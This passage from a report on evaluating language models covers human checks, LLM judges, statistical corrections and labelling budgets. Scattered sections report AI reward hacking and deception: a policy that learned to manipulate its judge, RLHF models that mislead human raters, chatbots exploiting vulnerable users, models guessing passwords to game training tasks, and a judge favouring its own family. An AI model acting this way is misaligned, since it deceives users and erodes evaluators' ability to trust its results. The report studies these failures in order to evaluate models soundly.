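0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

The people in this example could judge any single text less accurately than the classifier, but their judgments are still more useful because the model was not trained to get their approval.

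Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, provides an extreme demonstration of the fourth step. He trained reward models on human preference labels after reversing some of them at random. Another model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward models picked the best of the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64. With half of the labels reversed, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, and the answers picked in this way were no better than random ones. Yet the reward model's own score for the chosen answer rose steadily with the number of answers to choose from. It had to, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. (Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, not with people.)

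With Peng and colleagues' science-fiction results we can put a number on the error, if we treat the crowdworkers' majority as the truth:

change in score = change in quality + change in the score's error

19.3 points = 8.3 points + 11.0 points

More than half of the apparent improvement came from the last term. Nobody could have calculated it from the classifier's labels alone.

Automatic scores are still useful under this argument. If a score fails to rise, the training didn't work, so a team can discard the run without paying human evaluators. The tendency described in the third step also grows with the amount of training, so a classifier might start as a fair guide and become a poor one as training continues. Researchers can't tell in advance when this will happen, so they have reason to check the finished model even when an earlier version passed.

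### Why the check is affordable

Studies often leave people out of training because of the cost, but having people evaluate the finished model costs much less. In AlpacaFarm, the human labels for training cost about twelve times as much as having people judge one finished model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had 20,000 labelled examples for the morality task alone, but their evaluation used 210 raters, who were paid a dollar for each 16-question questionnaire, which took about five minutes. If each rater completed one, the payments would have totalled about $210.

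Training needs so many labels because the reward model has to learn to score every kind of answer the policy might write. A final check estimates only one average, such as the share of comparisons the new model wins, and a few hundred judgments can be enough to detect a large difference. Training labels also go out of date as the policy changes, while the final check covers only the final policy.

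This advantage shrinks if the team repeats the check. A team that has people rate 50 versions pays for ratings 50 times. If it then releases the version they rated highest, it also selects for those raters' mistakes, so that version's rating will probably be a little too high. Having new people judge the chosen version would fix this.

### A second judge, checked by people

The argument so far calls for a check that is independent of the training, but not necessarily a human one. Another language model could do it for far less money, and could score thousands of outputs instead of hundreds. However, judges can share errors, as when the policy trained at Meta got high scores from GPT-4.1 for text that manipulated that model. A team that switches to a second judge therefore needs some reason to trust its scores.

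*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) shows how people can supply that reason. The researchers studied whether reinforcement learning teaches chatbots to tell vulnerable users what they want to hear. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings: a therapy chatbot, a general chatbot that gets questions about harmful habits, and a chatbot that answers political questions.

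Llama 3.1 8B supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to answers that harmed them or flattered their views. In one example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replies that they would "be a fool not to try". The other users were more cautious and rewarded more responsible answers.

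The reward judge was supposed to score such replies highly, so it could not also measure the harm. Eshuijs and colleagues said they wanted to avoid a circular evaluation, so they had GPT-4.1 mini score each response from 1 to 10 for how strongly it encouraged the harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. By these scores, larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting and more in the other two. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's scores.

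The three authors therefore rated 150 responses themselves, 50 from each setting, on a scale from 1 to 5. They used the same definitions as the judge but didn't know which model had written a response, how far along its training was, or what score the judge had given. Responses from the last third of training were three times as likely to be sampled, which was sensible because exploitation should be most common there.

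To compare the judge with a person, Eshuijs and colleagues left out one author at a time. They measured how well that author's ratings agreed with the average of the other two, then did the same for the judge's scores:

| | An author against the other two | The judge against the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, all settings | 0.807 | 0.786 |
| Rank correlation, all settings | 0.822 | 0.831 |
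| Alpha, therapy | 0.723 | 0.680 |
| Alpha, general advice | 0.796 | 0.640 |
| Alpha, politics | 0.767 | 0.844 |

Overall, the judge agreed with two authors about as well as the third author did. Agreement was weakest on general advice, partly because the judge rated bad advice as less harmful than the authors did. Its average harm rating for these responses, converted to the five-point scale, was 2.5, compared with the authors' 3.3. On therapy the averages were 1.7 and 2.1, and on politics they were nearly equal. The judge still put responses in much the same order as people did. Eshuijs and colleagues concluded that its scores could show whether harm was rising or falling, but not how harmful the responses were.

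They also point out that their main measure is the difference in harm between gameable and cautious users. If the judge scores everything 0.8 points too low, the error cancels out in the subtraction. The 150 ratings aren't enough to check whether the error is the same for both groups, because all but eight of the responses were written for gameable users. (The eight were included through a programming mistake.) Perhaps the judge is accurate about harmless replies and too lenient about harmful ones. In that case the true difference would be larger than reported, so the study probably doesn't exaggerate the amount of exploitation.

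Using the authors as raters was quick, but they had chosen the definitions and knew what the study was about, so they probably agreed with one another more than three strangers would have. Researchers often make this compromise. In at least 13 of the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, the authors did some part of the work themselves, such as writing prompts or conducting the evaluation. In one of them, two authors wrote the feedback for training and two others carried out the human evaluation, so at least nobody graded the effect of their own feedback.

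The human check also covered only one of the two judges. Eshuijs and colleagues compared the other, the reward judge, only with another language model, and found low agreement. We therefore have good evidence about how harmful the trained chatbots' responses were, but very little about whether real users would have liked them as much as the reward judge predicted.

Still, the 150 ratings were important. The judge scored more than 15,000 responses to gameable users alone, so the authors read about one response for every hundred it scored. This is roughly the trade-off when a second judge replaces people, who read far fewer outputs but still have to read some for the judge's scores to mean much.

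### When approval is not the target

The four steps start from a claim about what people will think. Some researchers claim something else, and then the argument may not apply.

Kirk and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Korbak and colleagues that trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, personal information, and violations of the style rules for Python, a programming language. Korbak and colleagues measured success with the same automatic scores they had used in training. The argument against such circular evaluation appears to apply here, though whether the circularity is a problem depends on which of the three faults is being measured.

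For the style rules, the score is a count of breaches, and fewer breaches are what the researchers wanted. The count isn't standing in for anybody's opinion, so the second step of the argument fails. People would only be slower at counting. (A model could get a perfect score by writing tidy code that does nothing, but whether code is useful is a separate question that needs its own measure. Korbak and colleagues checked for lost ability by comparing the model's outputs with those of GPT-3, a more capable model.)

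Toxicity is different because a toxicity score is a program's estimate of what people would find toxic. The whole argument applies here, and Peng and colleagues' results for half-toxic text show how misleading such a score can be. Personal information falls between the two. A program can count phone numbers reliably, but it may miss a sentence that identifies somebody by their job, village and illness.

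A single study can therefore need human evaluation for one claim and not for another. It needs people when a perfect score would only be evidence of the result the researchers want, rather than the result itself. Most scores from language models are only evidence, including correctness scores when the judge has no reference answer.

### How reliable are the people?

Substantial evidence shows that people judge poorly in several ways. If they were no better than models, it would be odd to require a human check on a model's scores. But not all of this evidence counts against using people for a final check.

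The raters are few and unrepresentative. In most of the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model, and some evaluations used fewer than 25. In a 2022 Anthropic study, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. In WebGPT, an OpenAI project to answer questions using a web browser, five people supplied half of the feedback. The raters were overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. Only nine of 50 papers documented their raters well.

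These numbers limit what an evaluation can establish. If 25 young American graduates find a text politically neutral, we know that people like them find it neutral, but a retired farmer in Brazil may not. The solution is to recruit other people or make a narrower claim. Using a classifier doesn't solve the problem, because it also learned from people's labels. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier reflects mainstream American ideas of good behaviour, because its training began with an American comic strip.

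Raters are also careless or undecided much of the time. This does less damage in a final check than one might expect. Suppose people really prefer the new model in 65% of comparisons, but the raters toss a coin on 40% of them. The measured win rate is

0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 50% = 59%

If the new model were no better than the old one, the result would still be 50% on average. Carelessness therefore makes real improvements harder to detect, so a team has to collect more judgments, but it doesn't produce false improvements the way a score that the policy has learned to exploit does.

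Wu's study raises another doubt about human judgment. He asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had chosen it. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had already found it with photographs of faces and moral opinions.

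One question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The next page showed the other answer, which mistakenly says that Lucifer is a planet. The participant defended this answer, praising its "specific and accurate information".

Wu concludes that people construct many of their preferences when asked for them. That may be right, but the experiment tested whether people would remember and defend a choice, not whether they had chosen well. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side and had no reason to suspect that their choice had been swapped. Some who didn't report the swap still gave explanations that fitted the answer they had first chosen. In an ordinary evaluation, software records the original choice and nobody swaps it.

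The swaps suggest that explanations written after a choice are weak evidence of why somebody made it. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%, which is more worrying for evaluations. If raters choose this loosely, an evaluation needs a large number of judgments to detect a difference.

Language models were not clearly better in Wu's tests. He calmly told 15 of them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But the models could reread the reasons they had given. When Wu left only the choice in the conversation, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, although six models still noticed nearly every time. In another test, he described the choice correctly but pressed the model to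 change it. Half of the 13 models tested gave in more than about 91% of the time. The 15 models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, so these rates may have improved.

### When training has exploited people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a human weakness that is related to what a model learned in training, unlike small pools, carelessness and choice blindness. They trained models with a standard form of RLHF, then gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Both have known correct answers, so the researchers could tell when people were wrong.

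Although nobody intended to train a deceptive model, RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS.

The third step of the argument explains the result. For the reading questions, the reward was based on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Training a model to win such votes makes appealing answers more common, whether or not they are correct. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also read under time pressure and were probably swayed by the same qualities. Human evaluators provide an independent check only if their mistakes differ from those that training selected for.

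A program that accurately imitates hurried crowdworkers will also imitate their mistakes. If a policy learns to exploit those mistakes, a final check by hurried crowdworkers won't reveal it. The check would be more independent if the simulator were less accurate or made errors that people don't make. In Peng and colleagues' study, for example, crowdworkers could catch the classifier's errors because they evidently didn't share many of them.

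How much this matters depends on the claim. If a company claims only that customers will prefer its new chatbot, customers' preferences are the right measure, even when those preferences are mistaken. But if it claims that the chatbot's answers are more accurate, a win rate among hurried customers is just another proxy for accuracy. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they had correct answers to compare with. Teams that have such answers should use them alongside people's opinions.

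### Experts, more time and better tools

Whether a better-equipped rater would help depends on why ordinary raters miss an error.

More time helps evaluators who have the evidence in front of them but haven't finished reading it. A QuALITY passage can run to several thousand words, which is hard to read in ten minutes, let alone three. Someone who checks an answer against the whole passage should be harder to fool than someone who judges it by how well it is argued. Extra time helps much less when evaluators don't know what to look for.

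Tools help raters when the answer can be tested. A rater who reads a program may overlook a bug that running it would reveal at once. Such tools also improved the human labels for Skywork-Reward-V2. A language model's comments are riskier because they can be persuasive but wrong, like the critic's invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' debates.

Experts help when spotting an error takes special knowledge. In Gunjal and colleagues' sodium bicarbonate example, an ordinary rater could check the arithmetic carefully and still approve an answer that recommends the whole dose at once. A doctor would be more likely to see the danger.

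For questions of taste, all of this can make the evaluation worse. A linguist with an hour to spare may reward thoroughness that a customer glancing at a reply on a phone would find tiresome. Wu proposes having people state what they are looking for before they choose, which is cheaper and might help with any kind of rater, though he didn't test it. It seems most promising where raters would otherwise go by a general impression, and it would also let a team see when its raters are judging by different criteria.

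The company with the customer-service chatbot could split its evaluation this way. It could ask customers which of two replies about a late refund they would rather receive, giving them no more time than they would normally take. Separately, an employee with the refund policy open could check whether each reply states the right deadline. Together, the two checks could show that customers prefer the new chatbot's replies even though more of them state the wrong deadline, which neither check could show alone. The company should then fix the deadlines before release.

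## Running a human evaluation with few labels

The customer-service company now has a new chatbot and wants to know whether customers prefer its replies to the old one's. A few hundred human judgments may be enough, depending on how large the difference is and how the company collects them.

### Setting up the comparison

The company should take these steps in order:

1. State the claim. Here it is that customers prefer the new chatbot's replies. The accuracy of its refund deadlines needs its own check.
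2. Choose raters who fit the claim, in this case customers. Limit how much any one person rates, because 800 comparisons by eight people mostly measure the tastes of those eight.
3. Draw prompts at random from real customer messages that nobody used in training, and have both chatbots answer each one.
4. Hide which chatbot wrote which reply, including any name or sign-off that gives it away.
5. Put the new chatbot's reply first in a random half of the pairs, so that a habit of picking the first reply helps both chatbots equally.
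6. Record the length of each reply, and report the win rate among pairs of similar length as well as the overall one, since people often favour longer replies.
7. Fix the analysis before seeing any results. This includes the number of comparisons, how to count ties, and the grounds for excluding a rater.
8. Have somebody read about 50 pairs freely, with no form to fill in.

Fixing the number of comparisons in advance prevents the common mistake of stopping as soon as the difference looks statistically significant. Suppose the company plans 800 comparisons but checks the results after every 160, stopping if it finds a significant difference. If the two chatbots are equally good, these five checks give it about a 14% chance of finding one anyway, instead of the intended 5%.

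Reading replies without a checklist can reveal patterns that nobody thought to ask about. For example, the new chatbot might offer a discount in every reply, which customers would like but the company would not. To find out how often this happens, the company should count it in a fresh sample, because the sample in which it noticed the pattern may overstate the rate.

It also helps to compare every version of interest in the same study. *EuroExec* (2026), which uses human experts to evaluate language models on business decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would give different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

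### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose customers really prefer the new chatbot's reply in 55% of comparisons. The win rate in a sample will differ from this by luck. The standard error measures the typical size of the difference:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true win rate and n is the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 points, as large as the new chatbot's actual lead over 50%.

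The new chatbot would need at least 61 wins out of 100 to pass the usual test. That test finds a difference between two equally good chatbots less than 5% of the time. If the new chatbot's true win rate is 55%, it will get 61 or more wins only about 13% of the time. It is just as likely to get fewer than 50 and look worse than the old one.

For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company needs about

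n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

With 385 comparisons, a study would fail to detect a true win rate of 55% about half the time. A measured rate of 55% is just high enough to pass the test, and the measured rate will be below the true one about half the time.

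The 780 comparisons would cost about $520 at Lee and colleagues' price of 67 cents each. The company should spend this money on 780 different pairs with one label each, rather than 260 pairs with three labels each. Two opinions about the same pair partly repeat each other, so a new pair usually adds more information about the average. (It still needs several labels on some pairs if it wants to know how well its raters agree.)

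### Correcting the judge's win rate

If the company can afford only 300 human labels, it could have a language model judge thousands of pairs and use the human labels to correct the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a few real measurements with many machine predictions. It makes no assumptions about how the machine produces its predictions. Applied to win rates, it works like this:

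corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all pairs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the pairs that people labelled

Each label is 1 if the new chatbot wins and 0 if it loses.

In our example, the judge compares 5,000 pairs and picks the new chatbot in 62% of them. People label a random 300 of these pairs:

| | People chose new | People chose old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose new | 138 | 48 | 186 |
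| Judge chose old | 27 | 87 | 114 |
| Total | 165 | 135 | 300 |

The judge and the people agree on 225 of the 300 labeled pairs, or 75%. Across all 300, the new chatbot's win rate is 62% according to the judge and 55% according to people, so the judge's estimate is 7 points too high. The judge's win rate for all 5,000 pairs is also 62%, and subtracting 7 points gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

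Without the correction, the company would have been confident in a wrong estimate. The standard error of the judge's own win rate is only 0.7 points, so the 95% range is about 61% to 63%. Judging another 50,000 pairs would narrow that range without bringing it closer to 55%.

The correction removes the judge's bias but adds uncertainty, because the company estimated the 7 points from only 300 pairs. The human-minus-judge difference is −1 on 48 pairs, +1 on 27 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 75/300 − 0.07² = 0.245. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore about

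√(0.245 / 300 + 0.236 / 5,000) = 0.029

or 2.9 points, where 0.236 is the variance of the judge's labels. Using the 300 human labels alone also gives 55%, with a standard error of √(0.248 / 300), which is again 2.9 points. The company has gained nothing from 5,000 machine judgments.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

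corrected win rate = human win rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate on the labelled pairs)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's choices. The best weight here depends on how well the judge's choices predict people's choices. People chose the new chatbot in 74.2% of the pairs where the judge did, and in 23.7% of the pairs where the judge chose the old one. The best weight is the difference between these rates, about 0.51.

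Suppose the random sample happened to contain unusually good replies from the new chatbot, so that its win rate according to the judge was 66% on those pairs but 62% overall. Its win rate according to people would probably be too high on the sample as well, but by about 2 points rather than 4, because the judge's labels only partly predict people's. The plain correction would subtract 4 points, while the tuned one would subtract 2.

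In the company's actual sample the judge's two rates are the same, so every weight gives 55%. But the tuned estimate has a smaller standard error, 2.5 points, because it makes better use of the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would achieve the same precision on their own:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

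where n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of judged pairs, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's. Here ρ² is 0.243, so the 300 labels are worth about 389. The 95% range narrows from 49–61% to about 50–60%, and the company still can't be very sure that customers prefer the new chatbot.

The company has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, which adds uncertainty. According to Arawjo, tuning the weight can do worse than using the human labels alone when there are only 15 to 50 of them. He recommends at least 30 labels per condition, and his software pulls an unreliable weight toward a steadier value.

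Another approach starts from the judge's two error rates, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). A simple version of the idea works for the company's numbers. The judge chose the new chatbot in 83.6% of the pairs where people did, and in 35.6% of the pairs where people chose the old one. If x is the true win rate, then

0.836x + 0.356 × (1 − x) = 0.62

which again gives x = 0.55. It would be convenient to reuse these error rates for the next chatbot and skip the human labels. But if that chatbot writes longer replies and the judge likes length, the judge's error rates will change, and the old ones will give the wrong correction.

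### Why people should label a random sample

The correction works even if the company doesn't know why its judge is wrong, because a random sample contains each kind of error about as often as the full set does. This holds whether the judge favors length, politeness or bullet points.

This breaks down if people label only the hard cases. Suppose the judge was unsure about 1,000 of the 5,000 pairs, and was too high by 25 points on these and by 2.5 points on the other 4,000. Its overall error is

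0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 7 points

If the company has people label only pairs from the unsure group, it measures an error of 25 points and corrects the win rate from 62% to 37%. It would then scrap a chatbot that customers slightly prefer.

The company can label more of the hard cases if it weights each group's result by that group's true share of the pairs. For example, it could draw 150 pairs at random from each group and measure errors of 25 and 2.5 points. Weighting these by the true shares, 20% and 80%, also gives 7 points. But every pair needs some chance of being chosen. If people label only pairs on which two judges disagree, weighting can't reveal the errors that the judges share.

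Arawjo simulated labelling in which some items were more likely than others to be given to people. False findings became more common in tests that compared separate groups of items. Most tests that compared systems on the same items remained reliable on average, perhaps because an unusual item affects both systems and much of the error cancels out.

Random sampling also can't make up for poor human labels. If the raters hurry or aren't the people the claim is about, the method will accurately correct the judge toward the wrong standard.

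### The factor-of-two limit

The company might hope to make its 300 labels go further by judging many more pairs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this has a limit. Even with an unlimited number of judged items, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the company, that factor is 1.32, so its 300 labels can be worth at most about 396. With 5,000 judged pairs, they are already worth 389.

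Dorner and colleagues then asked how large the factor can be when the model under evaluation is at least as good as the judge. They proved that it's at most 2. A small example shows the reason. Suppose a judge answers 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and marks a model's answer wrong whenever it differs from the judge's own. The model and the judge make their mistakes independently. For 1,000 questions, the results are:

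| | Model 60% correct | Model 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers marked wrong | 360 | 90 |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 60 | 90 |
| Largest possible factor | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, so it makes as many mistakes with the stronger model, but there are fewer wrong answers for it to find. When it marks an answer wrong, it is right 86% of the time for the weaker model and only half the time for the stronger one. For the stronger model, people would therefore have to check the answers it marks wrong anyway.

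The proof assumes that:

- each output gets a score of 1 or 0, from both the judge and the people
- people label a random sample
- the method gives the right answer on average and doesn't use the content of the prompts
- the judge's agreement with the correct scores is at least 50%, but no higher than the model's own true score

The last assumption fits tests of factual knowledge better than it fits win rates. The company's judge agrees with people 75% of the time and the new chatbot's true win rate is about 55%, so the theorem doesn't rule out a factor above 2. But when two chatbots are about equally good and the judge errs equally in both directions, the judge would have to agree with people about 85% of the time to reach a factor of 2. People agreed with each other less often than that in most of the studies of preference labels described earlier.

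In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' choices as the standard, the factor was always below 2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it was often far below 2, and exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it slightly exceeded 2 for a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. These models are now old, and newer judges are better, but so are the models they have to evaluate, and the theorem depends only on how the two compare.

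Using the judge's scores without correction can be much worse than gaining too little from them, because it can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of yes/no questions right and marks a model's answer as correct when it matches its own. Model A gets the same questions right plus half of the rest, for a true score of 90%, and model B gets everything right. Model A matches the judge on 90% of the questions, including the 10% that both get wrong. Model B matches it on only 80%, so the judge ranks model B below model A.

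A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank models incorrectly. A judge that agrees with people 75% of the time could score one model up to 25 points too high and another up to 25 points too low, when all its mistakes favor the first model and count against the second. Dorner and colleagues calculate that to guarantee a correct ranking of models that differ by a couple of points, the judge would need to be correct more than 99% of the time for every model.

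A judge can get past the factor of two if it makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes a fraction ε as many, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could make each label worth up to four. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than writing one. A judge with the refund policy in its prompt might spot wrong deadlines very reliably, even if it's only fair at predicting which reply customers like. Dividing the items into groups before sampling can also help, although Dorner and colleagues rarely got past a factor of two this way with the strongest models.

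The limit applies to human raters too. If a company supplements a few expert labels with labels from cheap crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they evaluate, the crowdworkers' labels add just as little.

### When high agreement hides a wrong result

Researchers often check a judge against people, report high agreement, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, applies the correction described above to common statistical tests. He demonstrates it on two cases where high agreement would have misled a careful team.

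The first case uses artificial data. A student has built an app for practising job interviews and thinks its written feedback is too long. He adds two dozen style rules to the prompt, generates feedback on 60 practice sessions with and without them, and has a judge score each piece out of 25. Feedback generated with the rules scores 0.08 points lower on average, with a 95% range of −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules seem to have had no effect.

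The student then scores both versions of 15 randomly chosen sessions himself, without knowing which is which. The intraclass correlation between his scores and the judge's is 0.83 out of 1, which most researchers would consider very good. But the corrected estimate puts the plainer version 1.43 points ahead, with a range of 0.53 to 2.32.

Arawjo had constructed the data so that the plainer version was truly better by 1.5 points, but the judge's extra credit for length almost exactly cancelled this difference. The agreement score didn't reveal the problem because it mostly reflects whether the judge can tell good feedback from bad across all the sessions, which this judge could do. The judge's error was small compared with the spread of scores, but about as large as the difference between the two versions.

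But fifteen labels were not really enough. When Arawjo repeated the exercise with 60 random draws, the correction reversed the verdict in only about 63% of them.

The second case uses real scores for 860 essays by American students learning English, on four topics. Six language models graded the essays, and Arawjo averaged their grades. On 30 essays per topic, the averages agreed with trained raters' grades at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which is usually called substantial agreement. When analysed directly, the models' grades differed between topics by an amount that chance would produce less than once in 5,000 studies. But the trained raters had graded all 860 essays, and their grades showed no significant difference between topics. The models had graded one topic slightly too generously and another slightly too harshly.

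With the correction, the difference was no longer significant. Arawjo then repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of labelled essays. A researcher using the correction would have reported a false finding 3.7% of the time, as often as one using the human labels alone. Including the models improved precision, making each set of 30 human labels about as informative as 47 without the models.

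In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false finding was often greatest when agreement was high. For ratings on a five-point scale, it peaked at agreement scores of about 0.80 to 0.90. Random errors make a false difference between two systems harder to detect, so when a judge makes few of them, even a small bias can look like a significant result. For yes/no labels, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but false findings could still occur about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81.

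Arawjo therefore recommends applying the correction however good the agreement looks. If the judge matches people on all 30 labelled items, the method estimates its error rate as zero, although a judge that is right 90% of the time would do this about 1 time in 24. In that case, he suggests adding two invented items to each condition, one for each direction of error, and disclosing this in the report.

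As a rule of thumb, he considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label is worth about one and a half labels used without the judge. The company's judge has a ρ² of 0.243, so it is barely useful.

### Dividing the budget

Whether the company should use its judge at all depends on what people and judges cost. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices, a human label costs 67 cents and a machine label 6 cents. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, use an example with a much larger gap, $5 for a human judgment and 1 cent for a machine one. The company's design has a standard error of 2.5 points either way:

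| | 67 cents and 6 cents | $5 and 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 300 human and 5,000 machine labels | $501 | $1,550 |
| Human labels that the same money would buy | 748 | 310 |
| Standard error with those labels alone | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |

At the first set of prices, the company would get a much more precise estimate by dropping the judge and paying for more human labels. At the second, the judge saves about $400, because reaching the same precision with human labels alone would take 389 labels and cost $1,945. Judges are therefore most useful for supplementing expert labels, provided they predict the experts' choices well enough.

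*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends that the share of the budget spent on expensive labels, as opposed to cheap scores, equal the share of the uncertainty that comes from having so few of those labels. One of its experiments used 1,000 cheap scores and 50 expensive labels, which came from GPT-5 rather than people, though the arithmetic is the same. The shortage of expensive labels caused about 90% of the uncertainty, but the labels had taken only about 44% of the money, so under the rule more should be bought. The gap is wider in the company's case, where the human labels account for 98% of the uncertainty and, at the lower prices, 40% of the money.

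Saha and colleagues consider a different use of the budget, which is to ask the same judge about the same answer several times and average the scores. Some answers get nearly the same score every time, while others get very different ones. Their method first asks about every answer a few times to estimate how much its scores vary. It then sends each further question to the answer with the largest value of

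estimated variance / number of times asked

Suppose one answer's scores have a variance of 1, another's have a variance of 9, and the budget allows 20 questions. Splitting the questions equally gives the second answer's average score a variance of 0.9. Asking 2 questions about the first answer and 18 about the second gives both averages a variance of 0.5. In Saha and colleagues' tests, the method needed almost half as many questions as the closest practical alternative to get the same worst error on any answer. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices, since a small specialised judge may be more reliable than an expensive general one on some kinds of question.

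However, Saha and colleagues assume that a judge's errors on an answer average out to zero over many tries, so their method makes the scores steadier but does not remove the judge's biases.

A team can also choose which items to send to people. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for deciding from each input whether to use the expensive rater. How much these rules help depends partly on how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread. If the company's judge is accurate on delivery questions but unreliable on complaints, it makes sense to have people label a larger share of the complaints and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. If the judge's errors are spread evenly across message types, choosing by topic is no better than a simple random sample.

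## Deciding when people can be left out

When a team evaluates a model with an AI judge, people can write the criteria, label a sample to validate the judge, look into the judge's disagreements with people, and evaluate the finished model themselves. A team can often skip one or two of these four jobs, but rarely all of them. Which ones it can skip depends on what it wants to claim.

### Seven cases

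| Case | What people still do | Do people judge the finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answer | Write the tests and read some outputs that passed | No |
| Repeated tests of small changes, with a judge already validated on the same kind of prompt | Audit some disagreements, and label a new sample when conditions change | Before a major release, but not after each change |
| A new domain or language | Label a new validation sample | Only if another row requires it |
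| The judge also supplied the training signal | Judge the finished model, or validate an independent judge on its outputs | Yes, at least a sample |
| Contested values | Choose and publish the criteria, and label separately by group | Yes, with people from each group |
| Claims about users' satisfaction or behaviour | Use the product | Yes, real users |
| Medicine, law and other high-stakes uses | All four jobs | Yes, experts |

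More than one row can apply to the same system, and a team should meet the requirements of every row that does. For example, a chatbot that answers legal questions in Polish and was trained on scores from its AI judge falls under the rows for new languages, judges used in training, and high-stakes uses.

When a program can check the answer, human opinions aren't needed because passing the check is the result the team wanted. People still have to make sure that the check rewards only what the team intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes some computer-use training tasks that opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so they rewarded the model for guessing common ones. Anthropic noticed this through manual review. When it tested its models on other tasks with a login screen, all of them tried to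 guess the password every time. An audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded such tricks or made them possible. The environments had passed a quality check, but the models used in that check had been too weak to find some of the tricks. People therefore need to read new outputs whenever the policy becomes more capable, even if the checking program hasn't changed.

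A company that adjusts its chatbot's instructions every week can't run hundreds of human comparisons each time. If its judge has passed a check on the same kind of prompt, the judge's errors should affect the old and new versions about equally and mostly cancel out. They won't cancel if the change involves something the judge is biased about. A judge that scores longer replies higher may be fine for testing a new greeting, but not for testing an instruction to keep replies short. A company that keeps whichever version scores higher with the judge each week is also slowly optimising against the judge. Before a major release, people should compare the current version with the last one that people judged.

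A judge that works in one language or domain may be stricter or more lenient in another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark *HealthBench* discussed below, compared nine candidate graders with physicians on 77 cases. All nine scored the answers more strictly than the physicians did, and the least strict was chosen as the main grader. Strictness may not affect a ranking if the grader is equally strict with every model, but it could make a model miss a fixed pass mark that it would have reached with physicians' scores.

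If the judge also supplied the training signal, its score will probably rise whether or not the answers improve, so the team needs an independent check. A second judge can do most of this checking once people have validated it on the finished model's outputs. It should preferably come from a different model family and not be told which model wrote the answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

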